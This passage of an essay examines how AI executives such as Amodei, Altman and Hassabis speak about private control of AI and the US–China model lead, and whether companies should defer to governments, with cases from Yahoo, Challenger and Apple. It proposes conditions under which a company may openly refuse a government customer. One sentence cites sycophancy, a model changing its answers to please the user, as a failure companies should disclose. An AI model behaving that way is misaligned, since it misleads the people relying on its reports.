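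> One public index of general ability puts the best Chinese model about three months behind the best American model on sale. The best model anyone could download in October was six or seven months behind at hacking. Neither figure counts models that companies haven't released, including ours. Distillation has helped Chinese developers, but we don't know how much. I'd guess the lead would be a few months to a year longer without it, and we'll publish our reasoning so others can attack it. I think the lead is worth having if defenders use it to repair software, and the people who run the networks are the right ones to ask whether they can. Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from the export controls I support. Whether holding China back is worth the risks is for elected governments to decide.

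That version is less quotable, which is a disadvantage for anyone competing for a minister's attention with people who admit no doubts. But Baker came close to it on the same programme when she called six months her "best guess" and said that Chinese companies would have very capable models even without distillation.

### What leaders say about private control

Amodei said in September 2026 that he was "uncomfortable" with private companies building AI. He would prefer companies and governments to govern it jointly, rather than governments alone, according to Bolt (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*.

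Two months later, Anthropic went public with its founders holding a majority of the votes on most matters. He can defend this, since their votes protect the company from shareholders who might want it to release models faster. But neither the founders nor the trust that chooses most of the directors represents any government, so this is not the joint control he said he preferred. In October the company also kept the power to decide who may use its strongest hacking models, though it had earlier suggested an independent body for this.

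In August Altman repeated his fear that a handful of companies or people will control AI. He worries that people who are frightened of the technology will trade away "a lot of liberty for safety", which Wheatley takes as a dig at Amodei. Yet OpenAI keeps the weights of its most powerful models to itself, though it released two smaller open-weight models in 2025. Vast numbers of people can use ChatGPT, but they have no say in how OpenAI trains it or when it withdraws a version, so wide use is poor evidence of shared control. Altman could reply that publishing the weights of the strongest models would help hackers. That is a good argument, but withholding the weights for that reason also trades some liberty for safety.

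Hassabis once expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that developed AI, and the public to see AI only after the big problems had been solved, according to the journalist Kevin Roose's account, as summarized in *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026). He tried to act on something like this when DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

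Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb, and he has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against dropping the bomb on Japan unless it had first refused publicly stated surrender terms. About 70 scientists signed the petition, and Truman probably never saw it. Szilard could only try to persuade the government, but Amodei can also decline to supply it, so he needs more humility about authority than Szilard did.

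### Should executives leave the uses to government?

David Ulevitch, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says AI executives should drop their "god complex" and leave the uses of their products to government. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, argues for much the same division of labour in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026). She writes that Anthropic overreached, because a company with "zero accountability for protecting the nation" should not add restrictions to those that Congress and the courts have chosen. If Anthropic thought surveillance law was inadequate, she argues, it should have explained to Congress what AI could now do and pressed for a better law.

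Ulevitch has an interest in the matter because his firm invests in weapons makers such as Anduril. Its founders are also among the largest donors to the campaign for light AI regulation. Wanting companies to defer to the Pentagon is consistent with wanting light regulation, but light regulation leaves executives with few rules to defer to. Neuberger's criticism is harder to dismiss. She spent years at the NSA and became its first chief risk officer after Edward Snowden leaked its surveillance secrets. Richard Fontaine, the Anthropic trustee, runs the think tank that published her criticism.

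Her essay also contains a reason to doubt her conclusion. She writes that national security agencies should always ask whether something is wise, not just whether it is lawful, because law lags behind technology. If she is right, it is unclear why a supplier that foresees an unwise use should be satisfied that the use is lawful. She could not see why the Pentagon wanted the freedom to use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans.

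Executives who defer to a government can become complicit in what it does. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a government censorship order to a website abroad. He received a ten-year prison sentence. Yahoo said it had to obey local law, and members of Congress berated its executives for complying. Ulevitch could answer that he means elected governments, which is an important difference. But elected governments also sometimes do terrible things lawfully, so executives have duties beyond leaving decisions to government.

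Professed humility can also shift blame. An executive who says society should decide, when no law or institution allows it to, keeps full control while appearing to give it up. Outsiders can test such a statement by asking which body should decide and whether the company will be bound by its decision. Amodei has answered the first question by proposing a federal agency that could block a release, but the second cannot be answered until such an agency exists.

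Keeping quiet can also harm people. The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice to suit their customer. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. NASA had the authority to decide whether to launch, but only Thiokol could say whether it still vouched for its boosters in the cold. Respect for NASA's authority was no reason to keep the engineers' doubts from the people making the final decision.

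Neuberger would probably agree, because she wants companies to tell the military how AI fails. One of her examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answers to please the user, which could be disastrous in an intelligence report. Governments would depend less on the companies for such warnings if they employed more people who understood the models. Baker wants perhaps ten times as much technical expertise in government, and Chhabra thinks many AI researchers would accept lower pay to work there. Those researchers would need to give up their shares in any companies they assess.

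A company can refuse a government and still be humble about its authority if it meets four conditions:

- It refuses only its own work, and does not try to stop the government from buying elsewhere.
- It gives a reason that it is entitled to give, such as a limit of its product or a matter of conscience, and does not claim to understand the war better than the generals.
- It refuses openly and in advance, and helps the customer to move to another supplier.
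- It obeys the courts and any law that settles the question, even while arguing that they are wrong.

Apple's refusal to help the FBI in 2016 passes because Apple made its case publicly and in court. Musk's reported order to cut Starlink near Kherson fails because the troops had no warning and the decision rested on a guess about Russia's leaders. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 passes on most counts. If Emil Michael is right that the company expected commanders to phone for exceptions, it would fail on one, because Anthropic would have been judging individual operations.

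A supplier should give more notice before cutting off a customer who has fewer alternatives. If every capable company objected to the same use, they could offer to keep supplying the customer for that use for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while Congress decided the matter. But a company that believed the use would be a crime should refuse at once.
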